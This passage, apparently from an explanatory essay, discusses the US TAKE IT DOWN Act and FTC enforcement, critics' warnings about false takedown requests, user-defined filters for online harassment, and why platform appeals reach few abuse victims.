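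President Trump signed the Act in May 2025. Its criminal penalties applied at once, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). Platforms that break the rule risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised victims to report any platform that hadn't acted after 48 hours.

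The FTC also advises platforms to give each request a number and, if they haven't removed an image, to tell the person so and explain why. Such a reply is much closer to the informative ones in the table above than to "no violation found".

The law is especially useful to an atypical victim because nobody has to recognise the case as typical abuse. A man whose girlfriend has published his nude photographs makes the same request as a woman would, and the platform has to act on his statement. But the law covers only material that shows nudity or sexual activity, so it would probably not have covered the Instagram deepfake of a woman in a tight dress, and it certainly doesn't cover a case made up of forty-one text messages.

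Acting on a person's word also makes wrong removals likely. In *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act*, the American law professors Miers and Goldman object that the Act sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no chance to reply. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid. If it would have to pay the full penalty for ignoring a valid request, leaving the image up would cost it 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650 on average, and removing it would cost almost nothing. The FTC won't punish every failure, so the actual incentive to remove the image is weaker, but it still exists.

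Miers and Goldman wrote before platforms had to comply, so their warning is a prediction. They also slightly overstate the scope of the protection, which applies only if the facts make unlawful publication apparent. Still, a false request could silence a victim. Goldman's example is Anthony Weiner, an American politician who sent women sexual pictures of himself. Under such a rule, he could have had the pictures removed when the women published them as proof.

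A similar deadline for harassment would probably do more damage. A platform can learn most of what it needs to know from an intimate image, apart from consent, but almost nothing from a message about a light. Anybody who disliked a message could also demand its removal.

### Filters that people set for themselves

People can also protect themselves without convincing a platform that they were abused. Of the 116 abused students in the survey by Hakami and colleagues, 73 had blocked the abuser, 44 had muted them and 30 had changed their privacy settings. One woman felt safer after blocking a man who had threatened her across three apps. But a blackmailer contacted another student seven times from different accounts, and a private account doesn't keep out abusers who are already among a person's contacts.

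A language model could apply a filter that the man describes in his own words, such as "hide anything from her, or from a new account that mentions my house". The filter would follow his definition of abuse, whatever most annotators think. The filter should move the messages to a folder instead of deleting them, because he may need them as evidence. He could ask a friend to check the folder, so that somebody knows if she has been outside his house again. Filters would not help the defamed man on HeartMob, who was harmed by what other people read.

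### People who never complain

Appeals help only people who complain. In the survey, 65 of the abused students had reported abuse to a platform and 51 had not. Of those 51, 20 considered the abuse too minor to report, 15 were used to it, nine didn't know they could report it, and seven couldn't do so anonymously.

Suppose that 100 people experience an unusual kind of abuse and 55 report it. The platform accepts ten reports and refuses 45. Nine of those 45 people go to an outside body, and 37% of them, about three, win. Appeals have then helped about three of the 90 people whom the platform had failed, even if the platform carries out every decision.

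Platforms could reach some of the others by publishing their categories of abuse with varied examples, including a woman who stalks a man. Someone who doesn't think of the messages they receive as abuse might recognise their own situation in an example. Platforms could also show the examples unprompted, for instance to a person who has just blocked a third new account that seems to belong to the same sender.

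A successful appeal could also help other people. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use outside decisions to adjust their thresholds and retrain their moderators. If the man won, the platform could search for similar exchanges it had cleared, including ones nobody had reported, and have someone review them.
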